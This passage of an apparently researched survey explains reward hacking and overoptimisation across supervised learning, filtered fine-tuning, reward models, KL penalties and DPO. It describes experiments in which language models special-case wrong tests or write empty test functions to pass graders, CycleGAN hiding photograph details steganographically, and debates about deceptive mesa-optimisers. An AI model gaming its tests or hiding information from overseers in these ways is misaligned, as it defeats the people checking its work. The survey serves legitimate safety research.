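Dai then revised his original claim but still thought that supervised learning had two advantages. Its loss calculation is usually simpler than a reward calculation and so harder to hack, though he doubted that safety should depend on this. Supervised learning also doesn't explore, so it can't find a hack by chance as reinforcement learning can. If a supervised model does tamper, the method must come from the model's own pursuit of low loss, whereas in reinforcement learning it could also come from the training algorithm.

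Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model. Byrnes suggests, as a low-confidence hunch, that gradient descent has no way to reach one. A text predictor that pays slight attention to its effects on the outside world predicts no better than before, so no gradient strengthens the tendency. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimiser, replied that training doesn't need such a gradient to produce one. Many models fit the training data equally well, and training may favour a deceptive one because it is simpler.

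Byrnes answered that simplicity favours harmless models when the task is prediction. A robot needs to plan in the real world to score well, but a text predictor doesn't, and a predictor that doesn't plan should be simpler than one that does. This argument fails if good prediction already requires most of the machinery of planning, for example because the model has to predict people who plan. Such a model would need little extra complexity to plan on its own behalf.

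The exchange contains no experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that models can reason about their own grading, but they were trained with reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about models trained only on labels.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A model can influence the label it is graded against without tampering with it. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's events can affect those events if anyone acts on it. Byrnes distinguishes prediction, a guess about something that has yet to happen, from what he calls postdiction, a guess about an answer that already exists. Language models learn by postdiction when they train on stored text. The next word is hidden from the model but has already been written, so the model's guess can't change it.

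His example is a model that predicts a stock price while people secretly watch its predictions. They buy the stock when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they dislike betting against stocks. Predictions of a rise therefore seldom turn out wrong, but predictions of a fall often do, so the model gradually stops predicting falls. This happens even though every label was an accurate price and the model never planned to influence anything.

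A small calculation shows where such a drift ends. Suppose a stock would rise on 40% of days if nobody read the forecasts. Let p be the forecast probability of a rise, and suppose that readers' purchases make the actual probability

h(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

When a model starts by forecasting a 0.4 probability that a stock's price will rise, the price rises on 60% of days. If the model raises its forecast to 0.6, the price rises on 70% of days. The forecast settles at 0.8, where it matches the actual frequency. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the price rises twice as often as it would have without the model's forecasts.

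Gradient steps stop at 0.8 because each one treats the day's outcome as fixed. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 otherwise), its average is 0.4 − 0.3p, which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.10 at p = 1. A procedure that selects forecasters by average loss would therefore go past 0.8 and choose one that always predicts a rise with certainty. That forecaster has a lower average loss, even though it is wrong one day in ten, because its forecasts influence the price and make it easier to predict.

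Byrnes suggests three remedies. People can avoid looking at the model's expectations until learning has ended, or look at them without acting in ways that affect later data. They can also tell the model what they saw, so that it learns that its forecast caused the purchases. He warns that the last remedy isn't fully reliable, because the model may still misjudge its own influence while it is learning. The counterfactual oracle instead trains only on days when nobody read the forecast. In the stock example it would learn to forecast 0.4, which is correct only for days when people ignore it.

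### Hidden incentives in the choice of training method

Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, described an algorithm that scrambles all of a model's parameters after a failed episode and leaves them alone after a success. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current episode. But a model survives for long only if it keeps succeeding, and influencing future episodes is one way to do that. Dai pointed out that ordinary gradient descent does not select for such influence in this way. The gradient for one episode leads away from parameters that raise the loss now in order to lower it later.

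Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent.

One supervised test asks a model to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so zero is the best prediction for both at the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. The model can therefore make its later task easier by accepting a slightly higher loss now. Models trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this.

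The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often accepted lower accuracy in the present to make later predictions easier. The loss function and gradient steps had not changed, so the preference for influence came from selection between learners, as it does in the stock example.

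A reinforcement-learning test gave a similar result. At each step, an agent could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its current reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. An agent set up to maximize only its current reward should always defect. Agents trained with a basic policy gradient did, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs without any selection between learners, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. In those runs the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent usually repeating its last action. It therefore mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This makes cooperation look at least as good as defection, even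 though defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected which types of user stayed on the platform. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up changes in both users' interests and the mix of users. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only once accuracy exceeded 60%. The simulation's design guaranteed some drift, so the finding is that selection increased it.

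Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in most settings of the two simple tests, but it did not work well in the recommender. The results show that developers can't judge a system's incentives from its loss function alone, because the procedure for choosing between models matters too. The models were tiny, however, so the results can't show how often large ones exploit such incentives.

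### Perception trained on the main reward

A model can also spoil its feedback by misperceiving the situation. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a man, Ned, whose whole brain learns by backpropagation from one signal. When something bad happens, the learning rule changes every connection to make the bad signal less likely in future. On a camping trip, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

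Some of the resulting changes are sensible, such as a weaker desire to go camping there again. But Ned also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All of these changes reduce the chance of another alarm, but the last two do so by making him less likely to notice a spider that is there.

Backpropagation protected against reward hacking in the Rowhammer case because the corruption was outside the calculation it differentiated. The gradient does pass through Ned's eyesight, which is part of that calculation. The remedy is to train perception on a separate signal, as Byrnes argues brains do. On his account, low-level sensory processing learns from prediction errors, and the regions that compute reward do little or no learning.

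He would apply the same separation to an AI system that designs solar panels and reports on its work to people. If one reward trains both activities, the system may learn to choose words, including misleading ones, that help the solar-panel project. He therefore proposes training the part that chooses the words on a signal for clear and honest communication. He concedes that he has no specific plan for doing this, and that the parts of such a system might learn to deceive each other.

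The spider story is a thought experiment. In practice, consequences limit the damage, since a spider that Ned fails to recognise can still bite him. The argument is strongest where the reward depends on the system's own assessment of events and nothing external corrects that assessment.

### Training without feedback from consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that incorporates several of these precautions. The design, from the research organisation LawZero and its partners, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data.

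The first step is to prepare the data so that most text is recorded as a claim made by a particular source. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs count as facts. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth accelerates upwards, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it does. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people say instead of imitating it.

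Training must then be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective and the updates depend only on the fixed data and the prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing any data). Developers must not use the effects of releasing a prediction to reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, choosing between saved versions by how well they performed after release. Later observations can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

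The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published forecast as an outside intervention and estimates what would follow. This resembles Byrnes's remedy of telling the model about its influence. In the stock example, the Predictor would learn the relation h(p), and separate software would publish the self-consistent forecast of 0.8. If several forecasts were self-consistent, the software would choose among them by explicit, auditable rules. The software would also withhold any answer that the Predictor rated too likely to cause harm.

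The safety claim takes the form of a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If we group randomly initialised Predictors by their loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

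Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and random errors are rarely coordinated, and that C_bad is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. They have not measured either quantity, and they specify what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the outcome. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

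The most serious objection, from Hubinger, is that goal-directed models may be simpler and therefore easier for training to find, in which case C_bad could be large even though no signal rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to either appear in the system's explanations or cause coordinated errors that raise the loss. This reply is weaker for errors on questions that training seldom covers than for errors it would detect. The bound is useful because it separates how rare dangerous models are from how strongly training favours them, but it doesn't settle the dispute over how strongly training favours them.

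Consequence-invariance would also be hard to maintain commercially, because a company that keeps the model versions customers like and drops the others is selecting on consequences, much as population-based training does.

### Imitating people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the narrower claim that an advanced system trained to imitate people through ordinary supervised learning would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced system should imitate people well, so it would be very unlikely to take control and let humanity go extinct.

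Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments against their view, several of which concern a goal-directed part hidden inside the imitator. Suppose such a part directs the system's attention in order to improve the system's predictions. To seek power, it would need to represent its choices as affecting the Earth. A simpler representation, in which its choices affect only the current computation, explains everything it has observed equally well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would adopt the simpler representation and have no reason to look for something like a Rowhammer attack.

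Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner needs more than the detailed picture of the Earth, including its computers, that an imitator of people may already need. That picture covers what does happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. Connecting possible choices to the picture adds complexity and isn't needed to explain any past observation.

They also argue against a deceptive part that imitates people during training and pursues its own goal after release. Its only useful work during training is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, and in their words "a rock could do that". Gradient steps would therefore repurpose its parameters for more useful work, whatever it did to protect itself.

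Both arguments assume that training favours simple or useful internal structure, but Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion from the same assumption. Cohen and Hutter give more detailed reasons for their side in the case of imitation, but the question is still theoretical. The basic argument also doesn't cover an imitator that somehow acquired total power. No person has ever held such power, so the data contain no example of what a person would do with it, and the imitator would have to extrapolate.

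The most practical objection is that developers rarely stop at imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. They argue that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the base model is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs possible explanations by how well they fit the data. Even if imitation is safe on its own, later training on a score can remove that safety.

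## How training on fixed labels still goes wrong

Even when a model cannot change its labels, a falling loss does not guarantee the result the designers wanted. A wrong rule may fit correct labels as well as the right rule does, a model trained on mistaken labels learns the mistakes, and the loss can measure the wrong thing.

### Correct labels that fit the wrong rule

Suppose a model learns to tell correct programs from faulty ones, and every label in its training set is right, but only the correct programs happen to contain comments. A model that checks only for comments then gets every training example right. Geirhos and colleagues discussed this kind of failure in 2020, calling it shortcut learning.

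Gradient descent can favour a shortcut because its signal is stronger. Let y be 1 for a correct program and −1 for a faulty one, and let the model's prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures the program's logic and x₂ measures its comments. In the training data, the logic gives a weak signal, x₁ = y, and the comments give a strong one, x₂ = 3y. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and y, and both weights start at zero, each step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁. Training stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, where the loss is zero. A faulty program with comments like those of a correct one has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 3, so the model predicts 0.8 and classifies the program as correct.

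Weights of 1 and 0 would also give a loss of zero, and they would classify the new program correctly. No amount of training on these labels can separate the two solutions, but adding a few faulty programs with comments to the training set would do so.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on which programs the model is later used on. If they resemble the training set, accuracy improves as the loss falls. But if everybody comments their code, the model labels every program correct, and the lower loss brings no gain in accuracy. In both cases the loss is accurate on the examples it covers, so the problem is the choice of examples.

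### Demonstrations that contain the mistake

A model can fit flawed labels exactly and still fail. Suppose 1% of the reference programs tamper with the tests. The average label update for tampering is 0.01 − p, where p is the model's current probability of tampering. The update reaches zero when p is 1%, so more training on the same data does not push the rate higher. Training on a score has no such equilibrium, as the three-program example showed.

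A small flaw in the labels stays small if training ends with the supervised stage, but developers often add reinforcement learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding by Khalifa and colleagues that when hacking demonstrations make up about 1% of the supervised fine-tuning data, they prime a model to hack in later reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One likely reason is that the demonstrations make the exploit common enough to appear in the samples that reinforcement learning scores.

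A single bad label also produces a larger update than a single good score. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the label update as reinforcement learning in which an attempt that exactly matches the label earns 1/p, where p is the model's probability of writing it, and every other attempt earns 0. *GFT* (2026) also treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning with this kind of reward. In the three-program example, the implied reward is 3.3 if the label is the correct program and 100 if it is the exploit. The mean reward is 1 in both cases, so the score formula p(r − r̄) gives 1 − p, the label update from before.

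Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each label update by the model's own probability of the label, which cancels the division by p. The push towards a tampering label then falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, compared with 0.21 for a correct one, so a rare bad demonstration would matter little at first. But Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the method concentrates training on a shrinking share of the data. After 10,000 medical examples, a model trained this way averaged 2.19 points below its starting accuracy. Adding a KL penalty produced a gain of 10.65 points instead. Their experiments did not include demonstrations of hacking, so they did not test the protection against rare bad labels that the formula implies.

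### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another, is harder to classify. Part of its loss compares every pixel of an output with a fixed, correct target. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without labels matching each map to its photograph.

One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks learn to spot generated images, which pushes F and G to produce realistic ones. Realism alone would allow F to draw any plausible map, whatever the photograph showed. The loss therefore includes a reconstruction term:

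‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

To lower the first part, F has to draw a map from which G can recover the original photograph. The designers hoped F would do this by showing the photograph's content in the map's visible features.

The reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map was solid grey in that area, but G still restored the dots. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, fine patterns appeared in regions that had looked empty. F had encoded details of the photograph in these patterns, which is a form of steganography.

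They then damaged the maps to find out which information G used. Random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards faint detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, with little variation between neighbouring pixels, had far less effect. G therefore relied mostly on a faint pixel-level signal, and much less on what a person would see in the map.

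Training favoured this code because many different photographs correspond to the same map. Suppose that half the roofs a map shows in grey are white in the photograph (brightness 1.0) and half are darker (brightness 0.5). If the grey is identical for both, G can't distinguish them, and any output between the two values gives an average error of 0.25. If F instead makes the grey 0.005 brighter for white roofs and 0.005 darker for the others, G can magnify the difference 50 times and remove the error. Backpropagation through both networks finds such arrangements easily. Chu and colleagues observed that G became more sensitive to tiny changes as training went on, which suggests that it was learning to decode F's signal.

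Supplying the correct map for each photograph would not necessarily stop the model from hiding a signal in its map. In the roof example, the hidden signal adds 0.005 to the map's error and reduces the reconstruction error by 0.25. It therefore lowers the total loss as long as map errors are weighted less than 50 times as heavily as reconstruction errors.

CycleGAN meets the definition of reward hacking if the intended result is a map that visibly represents the photograph. The loss fell partly because of details that were not visible in the map, so that part of the drop did not improve the intended result. Chu and colleagues wrote that the model learns to "cheat". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly describes it as a system that recovers the original image without learning the intended translation.

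The case is weaker if the designers only wanted realistic maps, because the system produced them. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden signal made the maps less accurate. Later work on similar systems gives some evidence of practical harm. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that when an image contains a hidden signal, a face editor tends to rebuild the original face instead of making the requested change. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) proposes filtering out the fine detail that carries the signal in generated images of cell nuclei, although the filter also removes some genuine detail.

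Unlike ordinary training on labels, CycleGAN has no label for the map, an intermediate product that one network passes to another. A language model that learns from stored reference programs has no second network to receive a hidden message, so the result is most relevant to systems in which several networks train together and the loss checks only the last output.

### When a score chooses the labels

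Many developers use a score to choose the labels. They sample many attempts from a model, keep those that pass the tests, and fine-tune the model on them. Each training step is ordinary supervised learning with a target for every token, but the targets depend on the score.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, spelled out the connection, which builds on older results. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model which generated the data gives to an attempt τ, and let p(τ) be the probability under the model in training. Let R(τ) be 1 if the attempt passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The average reward of the model in training is then an average over the old model's attempts:

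J = E_π[ (p(τ) / π(τ)) · R(τ) ]

Every positive number x satisfies x ≥ 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio p(τ)/π(τ) gives

J ≥ E_π[ R(τ) · log p(τ) ] + constant

Attempts that fail the filter contribute nothing to the right-hand side, so it is proportional to the average log-probability of the attempts that passed. Fine-tuning on those attempts maximises this average and therefore raises a lower bound on the score. The derivation assumes that the old model could have produced anything the new one writes, and the bound becomes looser as the two models diverge.

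The three-program example shows what this means for hacking. Exploits make up 4% of the attempts that pass, so the filtered data consist of 96% correct programs and 4% exploits. A model that fits these data exactly will pass the tests 80.8% of the time, up from 25%. In general, one round of filtering and exact fitting raises the mean reward by

Var(r) / r̄

where Var(r) is the variance, across the model's attempts, of the chance of passing. A variance is never negative, so each round either improves the model's score or leaves it unchanged.

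If developers repeat the process with fresh samples, the exploit becomes more common. It always passes, while the correct program passes four times in five, so the ratio of exploits to correct programs grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. The ratio starts at 1 to 30, and after 16 rounds exploits outnumber correct programs.

A single round is much safer. The kept programs form a fixed set, so repeated training on them raises tampering to 4% at most, while reinforcement learning on the same tests would keep pushing it towards 100%. Qin and Springenberg treat the looseness of the bound as a weakness, so they reweight the kept examples during training to make the objective follow the score more closely. The resulting model reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This change is an advantage when the filter is reliable, but if the filter had a flaw, training would presumably follow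 the flaw more closely too.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, even without any training, picking the highest-scoring of many samples can lower the true quality of the output when the scorer is flawed.

### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

Filtering out every hack may not solve the problem. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment prompted by Alex Turner's suggestion that perfect outcome labels might still teach the wrong behaviour.

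The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, coding problems with their test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first generated solutions using a prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They then drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a second model to filter out the remaining hacks, and checked many of the results by hand, catching two or three hacks that the filter had missed. The final training set contained 146 honest solutions.

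The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these solutions with the original instruction in place, and another copy with the instruction removed. On new problems from the same source, the first copy hacked less than the model did before fine-tuning, while the second hacked significantly more, although its fine-tuning data contained no hacks.

The cause is probably the reasoning that the model wrote before each program, since fine-tuning treats every token of it as a target. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In one example, the model discussed working around the wrong tests, then chose to write the correct logic first. With the instruction removed, the model learned to reason about passing the tests without being asked to.

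The labels were therefore perfect only for the final programs. The token-by-token targets included many sentences the designers would not have wanted the model to imitate. The experiment fits the definition of reward hacking because training lowered the loss on honest programs but made dishonest ones more common.

A second explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even when the text shows no sign of it. This is thought to work mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning could not be the whole explanation.

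One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that filtering changes the distribution, since the training set excludes all hacking responses and the evaluation does not. Another suggested that the filter favoured problems that are hard to hack, where the model talks about passing the tests but still writes an honest program. Drawing ten solutions per problem reduces this bias but may not eliminate it. Several readers asked for a version trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the proposed cause directly.

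The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice variant, and they say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result is still a warning for developers who generate training data under one instruction and train under another, because checking the final answers won't reveal what the model learns from the reasoning.

### Hacking learned from demonstrations and from a score

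Supervised learning teaches hacking directly when the demonstrations are hacks. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on demonstrations from earlier projects, including the 2025 dataset *School of Reward Hacks*. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. After training with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B hacked in 69.0% of new coding tasks and Llama-3.1-8B in 87.9%. The rates under other instructions were almost the same, at 69.5% and 87.1%.

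The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error, so an empty test earned full reward. Before training, the model never used this exploit in the evaluation. After training, it used it in 49.8% of its responses, and in 53.6% when the instruction explicitly prohibited hacking.

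Zhao and colleagues designed a penalty that discourages the model from changing its behaviour when it receives no special instruction. It affected training on demonstrations and training with the flawed grader very differently. With demonstrations, Qwen3-4B still hacked 74.2% of the time under the training instruction, but its average rate under other instructions fell to 10.7%. With the flawed grader, hacking fell to 0.2% under the training instruction and to zero under the other three. Accuracy under the training instruction was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training.

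Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the form of the feedback. Demonstrations show the model the exploit directly, so it learns the exploit despite the penalty. A sparse reward can reinforce only what the model tries, and the penalty makes it less likely to try the exploit. The conjecture agrees with the earlier arithmetic on rare exploits, but the experiments do not test it. The supervised and reinforcement runs also differed in their data, their exploits, and the form and weight of the penalty.

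A direct test would use the same starting model, problems and flawed grader for both methods. No published study appears to have done this, and Jiang and colleagues also say that the field lacks a systematic comparison of the two methods. Yao and colleagues come closest by comparing image-question models before and after reinforcement learning, but in their study the signal changed along with the method.

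Researchers could run the missing experiment with filtered fine-tuning. One copy of a model would learn from a fixed set of its own attempts that passed the flawed tests, and another would receive the test results as rewards. In the three-program example, the first copy would settle at 4% tampering and the second would move towards 100%. A third copy could repeat the filtering with fresh attempts after each round. In the example, it would also move towards 100%, even though it trains only on labels. If real models behaved the same way, the repeated sampling would explain more of the hacking than the choice between a label and a score.

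## Learning from preference comparisons

When no test can grade an answer, developers often ask people to compare two answers. These choices are easier to collect than ideal answers and, once made, stay fixed like stored labels. Developers can convert the choices into a score and train the model on that, or train the model on the choices directly. Models overoptimise under both methods, for partly different reasons.

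### From choices to a score

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to scores. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers output a to output b with probability

P(a beats b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

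*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. A model already trained on good examples writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is often a copy of the same network with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the other.

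Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a correct median program and 0.5 to the version that fails on even-length lists. It then predicts a 62% chance that a judge will prefer the correct program. If the judge does prefer it, the loss is 0.47, and a gradient step raises the first score and lowers the second, both in proportion to the 38% chance the model gave to the opposite preference.

So far this is supervised learning, and the reward model's outputs cannot change the judge's choice. But developers then use the reward model as the grader in reinforcement learning, where a policy gradient pushes the language model towards high scores. The language model may start producing outputs that no judge compared, so the reward model's scores for them are unchecked.

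### What a KL penalty allows

To limit this movement, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model π₀. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange:

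r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the unique maximizer.

In the three-program example, suppose a reward model gives the correct program 0.8, the honest failure 0 and the exploit 1.0. The formula then gives these results:

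| Penalty β | Correct program | Honest failure | Exploit | Mean reward | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 50% | 2% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 4% | 8% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 0.05 | 35% | under 0.1% | 65% | 0.93 | 2.75 |

As the penalty weakens, the mean reward rises with each row of the table. The correct program's share peaks at about 89%, when β is near 0.18, and then falls as the reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

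The penalty limits the exploit only because the exploit was rare to begin with. The ratio of exploits to correct programs starts at 1 to 30 and is multiplied by exp(0.2/β), so exploits outnumber correct programs once β drops below about 0.06. No setting of β reduces the exploit below its original 1%, because the penalty contains no information about which high scores are mistaken.

### Measuring the rise and fall

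Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.19 for two samples and 5.9 for a thousand. In the example, the reward model would pick the exploit whenever it appeared among the samples. With 100 samples, that would happen 63% of the time.

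Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how answer quality changes with optimisation against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

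The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain over the starting model:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

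Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping the run early. The researchers caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

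They also considered the simplest explanation, that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score, and never falls. Since it did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure.

### What later measurements changed

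Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons mention at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

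When s and p both equal 1, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by 38%. With a thousand comparisons, increasing the KL budget above about 7.6 does not raise this maximum, but it still lets the model exploit the proxy's errors.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples that gave the best gold score. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on the proposed √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. These results are clear evidence of diminishing returns, but they provide little evidence for √(log M) over log M. The two larger proxies gave stronger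 evidence for the square root.

Aouad and colleagues also added realistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same general pattern held, but the fit was looser. Their experiments imitated KL-penalised training by reweighting answers the starting model had already written, without training a policy. They used no human preferences.

A gold reward model is only a model, so the fall in its score could be an artefact. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided this problem by checking answers to reasoning questions against the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

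One remedy for reward hacking lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its prediction error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is, and the selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. On GSM8K, the corrected rule peaked at 82.6% accuracy and still reached 81.1% with 512 samples.

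Yu and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored the reward and chose the most familiar answer. With 512 samples, it scored 80.3% on GSM8K and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, where it doubled the corrected reward's score. On the harder tasks, using this reward model made the selection worse, even with the correction. The results support the view that the damage comes from unusual answers, for which the reward model has the least training data.

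### Training on the choices directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the rearranged formula for the best penalised policy, r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. This leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

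L = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

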